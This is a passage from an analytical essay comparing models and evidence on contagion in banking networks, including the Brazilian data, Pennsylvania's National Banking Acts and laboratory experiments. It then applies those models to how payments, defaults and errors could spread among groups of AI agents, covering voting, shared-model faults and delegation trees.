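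The model assumes that banks share their risks and face independent shocks. With k partners, a bank's normal fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√k. If counterparties never reacted, sharing would only help, because smaller fluctuations take longer to wipe out a bank's capital. But counterparties penalize a bank after an abnormal fall, and the penalty does not shrink as the bank adds partners. For a well-diversified bank, the penalty is larger than any normal fluctuation, so it counts as another abnormal fall at the next quarterly check and brings another penalty. Battiston and colleagues call this trend reinforcement.

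The following figures illustrate the effect, assuming that a bank's capital ratio would normally move by 4 percentage points a quarter without diversification, that counterparties react to any fall larger than is normal for that bank, and that each penalty lowers the ratio by 1 point.

| Partners sharing the risk | Normal quarterly movement (points) | Chance of a first penalty | Chance that another follows | Average cost of a run of penalties (points) |
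|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16% | 23% | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 16% | 84% | 6.3 |

The chance of a first penalty is the same in every row because counterparties judge each bank's fluctuations against what is normal for that bank. The model therefore doesn't build in a disadvantage to diversification. A bank with one partner is mainly at risk from its own large fluctuations, while a bank with 64 partners is mainly at risk from its lenders, so the safest number of partners is in between.

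Battiston and colleagues model defaults that spread between banks, with creditors recovering nothing in the short run. They find that the probability of a large cascade does not fall steadily with diversification. Sharing risks makes banks' portfolios more alike, so when one bank is close to failure, others probably are too. Crises in their dense networks are larger and more frequent, whereas those in Gai and Kapadia's are larger but rarer.

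The result depends on the penalty shrinking more slowly than the fluctuations. If both shrank at the same rate, the chance of a further penalty would be the same for every bank, and more diversification would always help. Battiston and colleagues defend a constant penalty by pointing to fixed costs and indivisible transactions, such as a set increase in the interest rate or a set amount of extra collateral. That seems reasonable for some contracts, but it is harder to believe that lenders would treat a half-point fall at a strong, stable bank as severely as a four-point fall at a volatile one. In the model they do, because they respond only to the change in a bank's robustness, not its level.

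### Loops of lending

Losses can also grow as they pass around a loop of loans if lenders react before a borrower defaults. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) studies the interbank leverage matrix, in which each entry is one bank's claim on another divided by the lender's capital buffer. If lenders reduce the value of a claim by the same percentage as the borrower's buffer has fallen, multiplying a list of losses by this matrix gives the next round of losses. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which losses eventually grow or shrink each round. If it is below one, losses die out, and if it is above one, even a small loss keeps growing.

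The paper's main result is that a stable system can become unstable as the number of banks or contracts grows, even if the banks' average leverage does not rise. In a chain of four banks, P lends to Q, Q lends to R, and R lends to S, and each lender's claims are twice its buffer. If S loses 1% of its buffer, R loses 2% of its own, Q loses 4% and P loses 8%. The losses stop there because nobody has lent to P.

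Now R moves half of its lending from S to P. Total lending and every lender's ratio of claims to capital stay the same, but the network has one more loan, which closes a loop. If P loses 1% of its buffer, R loses 1%, Q loses 2%, and P loses a further 4%. On the next trip round the loop, P loses another 16%. The largest eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 1.6.

Extra links do not always have this effect. If every bank has the same ratio of interbank claims to capital, the largest eigenvalue equals that ratio however dense the network is. If the ratios differ, links matter because they may connect the highly exposed banks in a loop or leave them in a chain that ends. If every bank's total interbank claims are smaller than its capital, the eigenvalue cannot exceed one for any arrangement of loans.

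The rule for reducing the value of claims is also severe. Suppose a bank with interbank debts of 20 and a buffer of 4 loses 0.04, or 1% of its buffer. Its lenders then reduce their claims by 1%, or 0.2, which is five times the original loss, although the bank can still pay everyone in full. Under the payment rule in Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem, those lenders would lose nothing. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson use a milder rule, which barely affects loans to well-capitalised borrowers. The eigenvalue test is therefore more informative about a system under strain than about one with plenty of capital.

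*Pathways towards instability in financial networks* concludes that rules for individual banks can make the system less stable if regulators ignore how the banks connect. More banks and more contracts are not harmful in themselves, but a regulator who checks only each bank's leverage would not notice when the contracts between banks change from a chain to a loop.

### Banks that choose their own links

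All these models take the network as given, but banks decide whom to lend to. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2014), in *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks*, ask which networks banks would create. A bank in this model has money to lend but cannot put it into its own project, so it has to borrow from others to invest. This rule reflects the fact that money and investment opportunities often arrive at different times.

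Each lender offers interest rates that depend on whom the borrower lends to, so a bank that plans to lend to a risky counterparty pays more for its own funding. Interest rates therefore reflect the potential harm to direct creditors, which is enough to produce an efficient amount of lending in an economy of three banks.

In longer chains, a bank can ignore some of the harm its lending could cause, because contracts cannot depend on the rest of the network. Suppose bank 1 lends to bank 2, which lends to bank 3, which is deciding whether to lend to bank 4. If it does, bank 4's failure could bring down banks 3, 2 and 1 in turn. Bank 2 can charge bank 3 more for that risk. Bank 1 has no contract with bank 3, and the rate it charges bank 2 depends on the loan to bank 3 but not on what bank 3 does with the money. So bank 3 ignores the harm to bank 1. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the financial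 network externality.

Banks' lending choices can distort the network in several ways. Banks may lend when the economy would be better off if some of them kept their money, because each extra loan lengthens the chain along which failures can travel. They may also lend to too few borrowers, since a bank can sometimes reduce its own risk by concentrating its loans, even though this leads to longer cascades for everyone else. If large shocks are rare enough, banks in a highly connected network disregard the chance that one will bring down many of them, however costly that would be.

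Banks left to themselves can therefore make a network too dense or too sparse, depending on the circumstances. The advice from the fixed-network models is also harder to apply when banks choose their own links. A rule that limits exposures or the number of partners changes banks' incentives, so the network that forms afterwards may not be the one the regulator intended. Acemoglu and colleagues make this point about any rule based on network structure.

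Other models of network formation reach more favorable conclusions. In work by Babus that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss, banks form links to insure themselves against contagion and can create highly resilient networks. Di Maggio and Tahbaz-Salehi find that when banks lend against collateral, the resulting lending pattern is as efficient as the limits on contracts allow. The inefficiency in the 2014 model thus comes from unsecured debt and limited contracts, not simply from banks choosing their own links.

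### The assumptions compared

Hüser's *Too Interconnected to Fail* (2015) found no consensus on whether a complete network dampens or fuels contagion. It traced the disagreement to differences in the networks researchers study and in the size and type of shocks they assume. Glasserman and Young's survey adds that the effect of connectivity depends on what a modeller holds constant while adding links. The table includes these differences and several others, with the three main models first.

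| Model | What grows when links are added | Recovery from a failed bank | Who outside the network bears losses | What "shock" means | Do banks react? | Verdict on density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2015 | Number of links; each bank's total interbank debt stays fixed | What is left after senior creditors | Senior creditors, after other banks | A low return at one or more banks | Only by abandoning projects | Complete network best for small shocks; as bad as the ring for large ones |
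| Gai and Kapadia | Number of links; each bank's total lending stays fixed | None in the benchmark | Not tracked | One bank loses all its outside assets | No, apart from fire sales in an extension | Outbreaks become rarer but wider |
| Nier and colleagues | Number of links; total lending stays fixed | Debt minus a share of the bank's shortfall | Depositors, after other banks | One bank loses all its outside assets | No, in the benchmark | M-shaped; safe once loans are small relative to buffers |
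| Glasserman and Young | Nothing; they compare a network with no network | A share of what is left, equal for all creditors | Outside creditors, alongside other banks | Random losses at any or all banks | No, in the main results | None; the network adds little to average losses unless banks owe most of their debts to one another |
| Elliott and colleagues | Number of partners or total dependence, separately | Value of the stake, less bankruptcy costs | Outside shareholders | A fall in the value of an asset | No | More partners first spread failures, then insure against them |
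| Battiston and colleagues | Number of partners sharing a bank's risk | None in the short run | Not tracked | Small independent changes at every bank | Yes, with a fixed penalty | An intermediate level is best |
| *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* | Number of banks or contracts; average leverage stays fixed | Claims lose value before any default | Not tracked | Any small loss of capital | Yes, by reducing the value of claims | More links can make a stable system unstable by closing loops |
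| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2014 | Banks choose their partners | What is left after senior creditors | Senior creditors, after other banks | A low return at one or more banks | Yes, by choosing links and interest rates in advance | Banks may lend too much or spread their loans too little |

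## Bank records, history and laboratory experiments

Researchers cannot add loans to a country's banking system to test whether failures then spread further. Instead, they simulate failures using the loans banks actually made, compare a banking system before and after a law changed its structure, or recruit people to play depositors in a small artificial system. Most of these studies examine how dangerous contagion is overall. Only a few compare different networks, and those rarely hold everything else fixed.

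### Italy's real loans against evenly spread ones

Regulators often know each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not who its partners are. The usual way to fill the gap is the maximum-entropy method, which spreads every bank's lending over all the others as evenly as the totals allow, producing a complete network. Cont, Moussa and Santos, in *Network Structure and Systemic Risk in Banking Systems*, cite studies of Swiss, German, British and Belgian banks that relied on it.

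*Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) uses a record of who had lent to whom for all Italian banks to compare failures in the real, incomplete network with failures in the complete network that the maximum-entropy method produces. According to Gai and Kapadia's summary, the failure of a random bank was less likely to cause contagion in the complete network, but the contagion sometimes spread further.

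An example with six invented banks shows how both can be true. Bank H lends 20, borrows 20 and has a buffer of 5. The other five each lend 12, borrow 12 and have a buffer of 3. Suppose the banks actually deal in two separate groups, one with H and two small banks and the other with three small banks, and that lenders recover nothing when a borrower fails. H's two partners have each lent it 10, and each bank in the other group has lent 6 to each of the other two. Any failure then brings down the other two banks in the same group and no others.

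A regulator who knew only the totals would estimate that every small bank had lent 4 to H and 2 to each of the other small banks, and that H had lent 4 to each of them. In this complete network, the failure of any one small bank would bring down no others, but if H failed, each small bank would lose 4 and all six banks would go down. The chance of contagion would be one in six, compared with certainty in the two separate groups, but the worst case would be six failures instead of three. If the small banks had buffers of 4.5, the complete network would survive even H's failure, while the two separate groups would still collapse.

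Researchers can also fit the sparsest network to the same totals, replacing many small loans with a few large ones. Stress tests on that network overstate contagion, while tests on the evenly spread one understate it, so together they give a range for the true cost. This agrees with the small-shock part of the theorem by Acemoglu and colleagues, since both fitting methods keep each bank's total lending fixed.

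However, a complete network not only has more links than a real one but also evens out the loans, so that no bank has an unusually large claim on another. A real banking system might not even out its loans as it became denser. In the Brazilian data that Cont and colleagues used, institutions with more debtors tended to have larger average claims on each of them, and institutions with more creditors tended to owe more to each. The correlations are modest (between 0.2 and 0.35 at all six dates), and they come from comparing institutions rather than following any of them as it adds partners. They are still evidence against the assumption, common to most of the simulations, that each loan shrinks as links are added.

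*Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) compares observed networks with maximum-entropy estimates of them in calm and turbulent periods. Total risk was usually similar in the two, so the exact pattern of lending made little difference, but the totals differed significantly after Lehman's default and after the European Central Bank made very long-term loans to banks in 2012. Individual banks were typically more or less risky than their balance sheets implied, because of their position in the network.

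Even the observed networks are incomplete. Gai and Kapadia, citing a survey by Upper, note that banks generally report their exposures for a single day each quarter and leave out loans made and repaid within a day. National regulators usually don't know how much foreign banks have lent to domestic ones. Real networks are therefore denser than the records suggest, and the missing links could spread losses or help absorb them.

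### Brazil before and during the crisis

Brazil's central bank gave Cont and colleagues data on exposures between financial institutions, including loans, derivatives and foreign-exchange contracts, on six dates from June 2007 to November 2008. They combined institutions with the same owner, which left a network of about 125 groups with at most 1,200 links, a density of under 8%.

They made each institution fail in turn, assumed that its creditors recovered nothing in the short run, and added up the capital that the others lost. They then repeated this with every institution's capital already reduced by a market shock, and averaged the losses over the worst 5% of such shocks. They call this average the Contagion Index, which is different from Glasserman and Young's index of the same name.

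Most failures caused hardly any others. A few institutions could bring down three or four others on average, and the most dangerous could destroy up to 10% of the network's total capital. In June 2007 the highest Contagion Index was an expected loss of 3.48 billion reais, about 5,000 times the median. That institution owed the others only 1.64 billion, so more than half of the expected loss came from later rounds of failures. Cont and colleagues argue that earlier studies made contagion look unimportant partly because they averaged over all banks.

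The danger changed a great deal over the six dates, while the number of links barely changed.

| Date | Average number of debtors | Average claim, as a share of the lender's capital | Largest claim, as a multiple of the lender's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | 8.6 | 23% | 49 |
| December 2007 | 8.6 | 20% | 46 |
| March 2008 | 8.8 | 4% | 4.6 |
| June 2008 | 9.0 | 4% | 5.2 |
| September 2008 | 9.0 | 3% | 0.7 |
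| November 2008 | 7.9 | 5% | 6.0 |

Cont and colleagues found the largest potential losses in June and December 2007, and they note that these dates coincide with the start of the US subprime crisis. Judging by the table, a more direct explanation is that claims were then much larger relative to the lenders' capital. In September 2008 no claim was larger than the lender's capital, so no single default could have directly brought down a creditor unless a market shock had first eroded its capital. Density hardly changed between 2007 and 2008, so it cannot explain the difference between those years, and the data cannot show what a large change in density would do.

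The shape of the network around a bank did matter. Cont and colleagues measured the largest share of capital that any one creditor had at stake with each institution. The median was 229% for institutions whose Contagion Index exceeded 1% of the network's capital and 6% for the rest. The creditors of the five most dangerous institutions in June 2007 also had many links of their own, and many of the claims among those creditors were larger than the lender's capital.

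Cont and colleagues also conclude that the number of creditors is a poor guide to how dangerous an institution is, because the five most dangerous institutions had between 20 and 34 creditors and the median was 20. This evidence is unreliable because the same chapter gives an average of 8.6 creditors in June 2007, which is impossible if the median is 20. Half the institutions would then have at least 20 creditors, so the average would be at least 10. If the average of 8.6 is right, the five most dangerous institutions had far more creditors than average.

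The results also depend on the assumption that creditors recover nothing. Cont and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that creditors recover nearly everything, but no wave of defaults in Brazil tested either assumption. A study of one country's network also does not show how the same banks would have fared in a different network.

### Pennsylvania before and after the National Banking Acts

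A law can change how banks are connected without changing the rest of the country. *Bank Networks and Systemic Risk* (Anderson, Paddrik and Wang, 2019) studies the National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864, which the US Congress passed during the Civil War to create demand for government bonds. The Acts also set rules for where banks could keep their reserves, which changed lending between banks. The figures below come from the working paper of the same title by Paddrik, Park and Wang (2016); Haelim Park later published as Haelim Anderson.

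Pennsylvania had no legal reserve requirement before the Acts. Under them, a country bank had to hold reserves equal to 15% of its deposits, but could keep up to three-fifths of those reserves at banks in larger cities. Banks in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh had to hold 25% and could keep half of that in New York. New York banks had to keep their whole 25% in their own vaults. City banks paid 2% interest on the reserves deposited with them, so other banks often deposited as much as the law allowed, and reserves tended to collect in New York.

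This period is convenient to study because banks were exposed to one another only through deposits. Pennsylvania's state banks also reported which banks held their deposits and how much each held, whereas most states published only a total or nothing. The data cover 1862, before the Acts, and 1867. The table lists some of the changes, and its first two rows are sums of figures from the working paper.

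| | 1862 | 1867 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deposit links from Pennsylvania banks | 207 | 208 |
| Share of recorded deposits held in New York | 43% | 57% |
| Average number of depositing banks per New York bank | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Most depositing banks at one New York bank | 10 | 18 |
| Average number of banks holding a country bank's deposits | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Cash as a share of New York banks' assets | 19% | 38% |

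The number of links stayed the same while the number of Pennsylvania banks in the sample grew from 90 to 171, so the network had fewer links per bank. Its deposits also became more concentrated in New York. The shape of the network changed most, with hubs that had about twice as many depositors.

Paddrik and colleagues built a model in which distress can spread in both directions between banks. Each bank has cash, long-term investments and deposits at other banks. If its customers withdraw more than it has in cash, it withdraws its own deposits from city banks. If that is not enough, it sells investments at a loss, and its remaining depositors rush to withdraw. Depositors also leave when a bank becomes too likely to fall short later. Local customers and other banks rank equally as creditors, as they did at the time.

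Paddrik and colleagues then simulated two types of crisis with each year's records. In one, country banks run short of cash and withdraw their deposits from the cities. In the other, New York banks lose money on their investments. They compared the two years by the probability that many banks would have to sell investments at once. This probability was lower in the 1867 network after withdrawals from the countryside or moderate losses in New York, but higher when New York's losses were large enough to cause mass withdrawals from the best-connected banks. The published article reports the same result for large shocks to banks in the financial centres.

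A hub with more depositors can spread a moderate loss thinly enough that they all survive, but a large loss brings down more banks. Suppose each bank that deposits in New York has placed 10 there and has a buffer of 3. If a New York bank with three depositors falls 12 short, each depositor loses 4 and all three fail. With six depositors, each would lose only 2 and none would fail. A shortfall of 24 would bring down every depositor in either case, three at the first bank and six at the second.

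Paddrik and colleagues liken this to the large-shock theorem, and the reversal is similar. But the theorem compares networks of equal banks that differ in how evenly loans are spread, whereas the Acts created larger hubs. The Pennsylvania result is closer to the simulations by Caccioli and colleagues, in which networks with hubs are safer when a random bank fails and more dangerous when the best-connected bank does.

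Banks' balance sheets also changed between the two years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network. New York banks doubled the share of their assets held in cash, and their equity fell from 35% to 25% of total funding. Paddrik and colleagues attribute the system's resilience to withdrawals by country banks partly to the city banks' large cash holdings. Isolating the effect of the network's shape would require simulations that pair the 1862 balance sheets with the 1867 pattern of deposits, and vice versa.

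Some of the apparent concentration may come from the records themselves. State banks reported all their deposits at other banks, but examiners of the new national banks named only the approved banks that held legal reserves. For a Philadelphia bank, those had to be in New York, so it is unsurprising that the share of Philadelphia banks' recorded deposits held in New York rose from 64% in 1862 to 100% in 1867. On average, about half of a national bank's deposits with other banks were in one place. To make the two years comparable, Paddrik and colleagues removed links to any bank that held less than 20% of a depositor's total. They regard their counts of New York's links as conservative, since most of the links they removed were to small country banks. In New York banks' own records, the deposits held for other banks also became much more concentrated after the Acts.

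The panics that followed are harder to interpret. Four of the five major panics between 1863 and 1913 began with a financial shock in New York, such as the failure of the Knickerbocker Trust Company in 1907, while the 1893 panic started among country banks. This fits a system that was fragile at its centre, but it does not show that the old network would have done better under the same shocks. The New York Clearinghouse, an association of the city's banks, also lent to members against their loans and bonds during the panics, and in three of them banks stopped converting deposits into cash. Those measures limited contagion, which researchers would need to observe to test the theory.

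### Depositors in a laboratory

Researchers can change the network in an experiment and keep everything else the same. In *Financial Contagion in the Laboratory*, Duffy, Karadimitropoulou and Parravano (2019) asked people to play depositors deciding whether to withdraw money from banks that held deposits in one another, based on Allen and Gale's four-bank model. The experiment compared a complete network with an incomplete one, and varied how much a bank lost by selling its long-term investments early.

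When early sales were costly, contagion was significantly less likely in the complete network, as Allen and Gale predicted. This is stronger evidence than another simulation would be because the depositors were real people, who may run from a bank that could have survived or stay with one that cannot. Either mistake could have eliminated the difference between the networks.

The loss from selling assets early should matter too. In the ring described at the start, early sales raised only 30% of face value and all four banks failed. If early sales raised 80%, Bank A could get 13.3 in cash without provoking a run, well over the 7 it needed. Even if its customers panicked anyway, A would recover 115 against debts of 125, so the bank that had deposited 25 with it would lose only 2. The ring would then survive, and adding links could do little to improve it. The theory therefore predicts that the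 complete network's advantage will show up mainly when selling early causes large losses.

The experiment cannot show how bankers would behave, because its participants were depositors and did not choose which banks lent to one another. Four banks are also too few to produce the rare but very wide outbreaks that Gai and Kapadia describe. A complete network of four banks is much denser than a ring, but it also spreads each bank's deposits over more partners, so the result does not separate the effect of having more links from the effect of having smaller ones.

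In an August 2018 draft, Duffy and colleagues described their study as the first laboratory experiment on the structure of interbank networks. Choi, Gallo and Wallace had reported a market experiment on contagion in *Financial Contagion in Networks* (2017). Few laboratory studies seem to have followed, so the case for the complete network rests on very little experimental work.

### Why large shocks remain almost untested

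Most of this evidence concerns small shocks, in which one bank fails while the others keep most of their capital. In the theorem, a dense network does harm when a loss exceeds the system's spare funds and interbank debts are very large. Real banking systems may seldom meet these two conditions.

In Cont and colleagues' simulations of capital rules in Brazil, total capital was at least 2.6 times total interbank exposures. If all 125 groups had been average in size and had lent equally to one another, each lender would have lost about 0.3% of its capital in a single default. It would have lost only 38% if all its debtors had defaulted, so its capital would have had to fall by more than 60% before defaults alone could bring it down. The contagion that Cont and colleagues found came from unequal exposures, above all from a few institutions whose claims on others far exceeded their capital.

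A common shock could close part of that gap by eroding every institution's capital at once. Cont and colleagues found that market shocks considerably increased the share of claims larger than the lender's capital. However, their calculation starts with one institution failing in the actual network, so it does not compare dense and sparse networks when capital is low.

Governments usually step in when a shock becomes large enough to threaten the system. Gai and Kapadia ask how far contagion would have spread if the US government had let AIG fail in 2008, which nobody could observe because the government rescued the company. These interventions also bias the historical data, because the failures that authorities allow to run their course tend to be the ones they expect to be harmless.

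Researchers have also had trouble getting data to study smaller failures. Anderson told the American Economic Association that financial networks are hard to study because they come in many types and information is lacking. The Pennsylvania records are unusual in naming individual banks, but they are more than 150 years old.

Laboratory experiments avoid both problems because the experimenter knows every link, can rule out rescues and can set the size of the first loss. Duffy and colleagues varied the network and the cost of early sales. A similar experiment could add a network of two separate pairs and raise the initial loss in steps until it exceeded what all four banks could absorb together. If the theory is right, the complete network should have the fewest failures when the loss is small, but more than the pairs when it is large.

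## What would count as a loan, a buffer and a default among AI agents

The bank models apply to AI agents only if something among agents behaves like a loan, a capital buffer and a default. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model inside software that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. The table gives the closest matches, which are inferences from the bank models, not findings from research on agents. The worked examples that follow are illustrations.

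| In a banking network | Where agents owe money or services | Where agents use each other's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Credit, or a service that a customer has paid for in advance | Reliance on another agent's output |
| Shock | Lost funds or a breakdown | A wrong output |
| Capital buffer | The money or time an agent can lose and still meet its commitments | The wrong inputs an agent can receive and still be right, plus the capacity to check |
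| Default | A missed payment or delivery | A wrong output that results from a wrong input |
| Senior creditors | Users, sponsors or insurers | People who act on the final result |
| Weak connection between groups | Small claims across the boundary | Checks on whatever crosses the boundary |

### Agents that owe each other money or services

Suppose agent A has accepted payment to process 25 documents for each of four other agents, and then breaks down. Each customer is 25 documents short, whereas a single customer would have been 100 short. A customer with enough spare time or money to cover the 25 documents still meets its own commitments, but one without it delivers late and leaves its own customers short too. The bank results apply directly here, including the danger of a shortfall larger than the agents' combined spare capacity. But failures can spread this way only if agents' claims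 are large relative to their buffers and the agents holding those claims also owe work or money to others.

The payments that agents make in 2026 mostly create no debt. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes x402 as the most widely deployed system. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server returns a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay in stablecoins (digital tokens that track the dollar), and an intermediary submits the payment to a blockchain. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that developers put money in an agent's wallet beforehand, and that more than 87% of x402 payments on the Base blockchain are for less than 10 cents. When the wallet is empty, the agent stops buying, so its suppliers lose future sales but have no unpaid claims.

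Most of these payments do not pass between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. They classify 21% as fictitious, because the money went back to the payer or round a closed loop, and another 64% as internal to a group of linked wallets. Independent sellers received between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The payments form stars, each centred on one operator, so one operator's failure would have few routes to the others. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that the volume of x402 payments fell 93% in 2026.

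Delayed payment is closer to a loan. x402's *Batch Settlement* documentation describes a scheme in which a buyer deposits money in escrow, signs a voucher with each request, and lets the seller redeem the vouchers later in batches. x402 calls the voucher a cumulative "I owe you", but the money is already set aside, so the recovery rate is 100% if the seller claims in time. The buyer can withdraw its deposit only after a delay. In the documentation's example, the delay is a day and the seller claims every minute. A seller could still go unpaid through its own failure, if it loses its vouchers when its server restarts. Mastercard's system for agent payments also allows batched vouchers, but it was still a pilot in October 2026, according to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026).

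A few companies lend to agents. FintecDaily's *把「借钱还钱」写成简历，Priors 在 Robinhood 链上卖 AI 信用* (2026) describes Priors, which lends them $5 to $500 for up to a month. By Priors' count, about 292 agents had made nearly 50,000 repayments on loans averaging about $7, and lenders had lost nothing. That is about 170 repayments per agent, which FintecDaily interprets as owners repeatedly paying the 1% fee to build a credit score. If an agent defaults, its sponsor's capital covers the loss before the lenders lose anything.

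Bank of Bots, a US company, claims to have made the first loan that an AI agent applied for, signed and received by itself, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents*. The company argues that agents need such loans because even an agent with profitable work stops when its wallet is empty. In banking terms, that agent is illiquid but not insolvent. Lending to agents is far from universal, though. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a marketplace for agents, had payments but no lending or insurance.

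Both lenders finance agents from outside, and neither account describes agents lending to each other. A default therefore costs the sponsor or lender money but does not start a chain of defaults, so network density hardly matters. Density would start to matter if agents gave credit to their own customers. A sponsor that backs many agents could also link them, because losses on some might force it to withdraw support from the rest.

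### Why errors do not divide

With so little debt between agents, contagion is more likely to travel through their outputs. A loss of 100 divided among four lenders costs each of them 25, but a false statement sent to four agents is not divided. If an agent wrongly reports that a supplier has closed, every agent that acts on the report will cancel its orders, whether there are four of them or eight. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, banks pass on no more than they have lost, so adding lenders makes each one's share smaller. Errors have no such limit, so adding recipients does not reduce the effect on each one.

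The threshold models of Blume and colleagues are a closer match, since extra neighbours in those models don't soften the effect of a failed one. Errors also differ from shocks in linear supply networks, where a gain at one firm cancels a loss at another, because a correct output cancels a wrong one only if some agent compares the two.

Defaults are easier to notice than errors. A bank knows when a payment hasn't arrived, and software can easily detect a missing document. But a wrong document may look exactly like a right one, so the receiving agent uses it and passes on the result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which mistakes grow as they spread through a group of agents. It covers only agents under one organisation's control, and it identifies types of failure without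 estimating how often they happen.

Each outgoing link exposes one more agent to an error. An extra incoming link can protect the receiving agent, but only if that agent compares independent sources.

### Needing every input, or taking a vote

Suppose an agent receives several inputs, each independently wrong 10% of the time. If the task needs all of them, one wrong input spoils it. If the inputs are answers to the same yes-or-no question, the agent can go with the majority. The last column of the table instead assumes that half of each input's 10% error rate comes from a fault that affects all the inputs at once.

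| Number of inputs | Failure rate if all are needed | Failure rate under a majority vote | Failure rate under a majority vote with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

If five inputs are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five are right 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so a task that needs them all fails 41% of the time. A majority vote on the same inputs fails only if at least three are wrong. Adding inputs makes failure more likely when the task needs them all and less likely under a majority vote, even though both arrangements have the same number of links.

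The vote fails at least 5% of the time, because the shared fault occurs that often and makes every voter wrong. Adding voters removes only the independent errors. When a task needs all the inputs, the shared fault lowers the failure rate. Five such inputs fail about 27.5% of the time with a shared fault, compared with 41% without one, because their errors tend to occur together and so affect fewer tasks. Using one model for every agent may therefore be reasonable when the agents do different parts of a job, but a poor choice when they check each other.

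A majority vote resembles Gai and Kapadia's vulnerability rule for banks. An agent that takes a vote can be wrong only if at least half its sources are wrong, so its buffer is half its claims. One wrong source can therefore mislead it only if it has one source or, in a tie, two. In a Poisson network, a buffer that large leaves no contagion window, so one wrong agent could not set off a wide cascade if all agents vote this way. An agent that needs every input to be right has no buffer. One error can then spread widely whenever each output goes to more than one such agent on average, and adding links never closes the contagion window.

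The protection also depends on how much weight the agent gives each source. If one source gets more than half the weight, the agent depends on that source alone, no matter how many others it consults, much like a bank with one claim larger than its buffer.

Voting also has a tipping point when many agents are wrong at once. Suppose every agent in a large group replaces its yes-or-no answer with the majority answer of several others chosen at random. The table shows how many agents are wrong after one round.

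| Wrong at the start | Wrong after one round with 5 sources each | Wrong after one round with 11 sources each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

More links speed up correction when fewer than half the agents are wrong and speed up the spread of the error when more than half are. This comes closest to the reversal that Acemoglu and colleagues proved for small and large shocks, but the mechanism is different. Here the threshold is the share of agents that are wrong, and it stays at half however dense the network is.

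### Sources that are not independent

A group of agents can cross that threshold at once if they run on the same model and an input triggers the same mistake in all of them. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report calls this "monoculture collapse", and it corresponds to simultaneous shocks at many banks. A majority vote among five agents is still correct when two of them are wrong, but a fault in a model they all share makes all five wrong.

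Agents can also lose their independence through the links between them. Reid and colleagues describe a "conformity bias" that leads agents to reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus. Suppose, for example, that one of five voters answers first, and the other four each copy that answer half the time and otherwise answer independently. Each voter is still wrong 10% of the time, but these four links raise the chance that the majority is wrong from 0.9% to about 7.6%.

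If all five voters had repeated the first one's answer, the vote would fail 10% of the time, as often as a single agent. The number of links into an agent is therefore a poor measure of its protection. A better measure is the number of sources that could fail independently. Counting them requires tracing where each answer came from and which model produced it.

### Dividing a task among agents

In many groups of agents, a lead agent splits a task into parts, gives each part to another agent and combines the results without a vote. Rong He's recent preprint *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts this with the theory of unreliable circuits, in which several copies of the same signal feed into one component and the extra copies help to correct errors. Agents working on different subtasks don't produce copies of the same result, so the lead agent needs all their results.

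Rong He models a group of agents as a tree. Agents at the bottom collect N findings, and each agent above them summarises what it receives, up to the lead agent at the top. With k levels of summarising, the number of findings that reach the final answer is

Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N¹⁻ᵟ.

Here C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, and μ is the chance that an agent correctly understands instructions from the agent above. The exponent δ measures how quickly findings get lost as an agent handles more of them. Since C and μ cannot exceed one, each added level can only lose findings.

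Rong He estimated the three constants from existing records of agents at work. In 600 research sessions, δ was 0.34, and across the 16,082 searches in those sessions, C was 0.57. In 1,012 records of agents working together, μ was 0.94. Out of 100 findings, a lead agent working alone would carry about 12 into its answer, and one with an intermediate level of agents would carry about 6.

The case for the intermediate level is that it shields the lead agent from errors. The lead agent's working memory lasts for the whole task, and removing an item from it is costly, whereas the other agents' memories disappear when they finish. If each item that the lead agent takes in has a chance ε of being wrong, its record stays free of errors with probability

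(1 − ε) raised to the power N¹ᐟᵏ.

A lead agent with a 2% error rate per item read has a 13% chance of an error-free record if it reads 100 findings, and an 82% chance if it reads ten summaries of ten findings each. Rong He weighs this benefit against the lost findings and concludes that two or three levels are best at the scale of the sessions studied.

However, the formula treats a summary of ten findings as no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, when the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is 18%. If the summaries passed on every error, the lead agent's chance of an error-free record would again be 13%. By Rong He's estimates, about 2.6 of every ten true findings get through. If errors got through at the same rate, the chance would be about 59%. Dividing the work therefore protects the lead agent only if errors are lost or corrected before reaching it.

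The estimates have other weaknesses, several of which the preprint acknowledges. The formula for errors treats one wrong item as a complete failure, although most long tasks could still succeed with one. The value of C comes from only one kind of step, in which a search result enters an agent's next turn. It also counts as lost any findings that the agent had no use for. The value of μ comes mostly from one software framework.

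The same records suggest that long chains of agents were rare. Of 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, 7.8% involved a second agent, and none had more than one level of delegation. An error in these sessions would therefore have passed through few agents before reaching a person.

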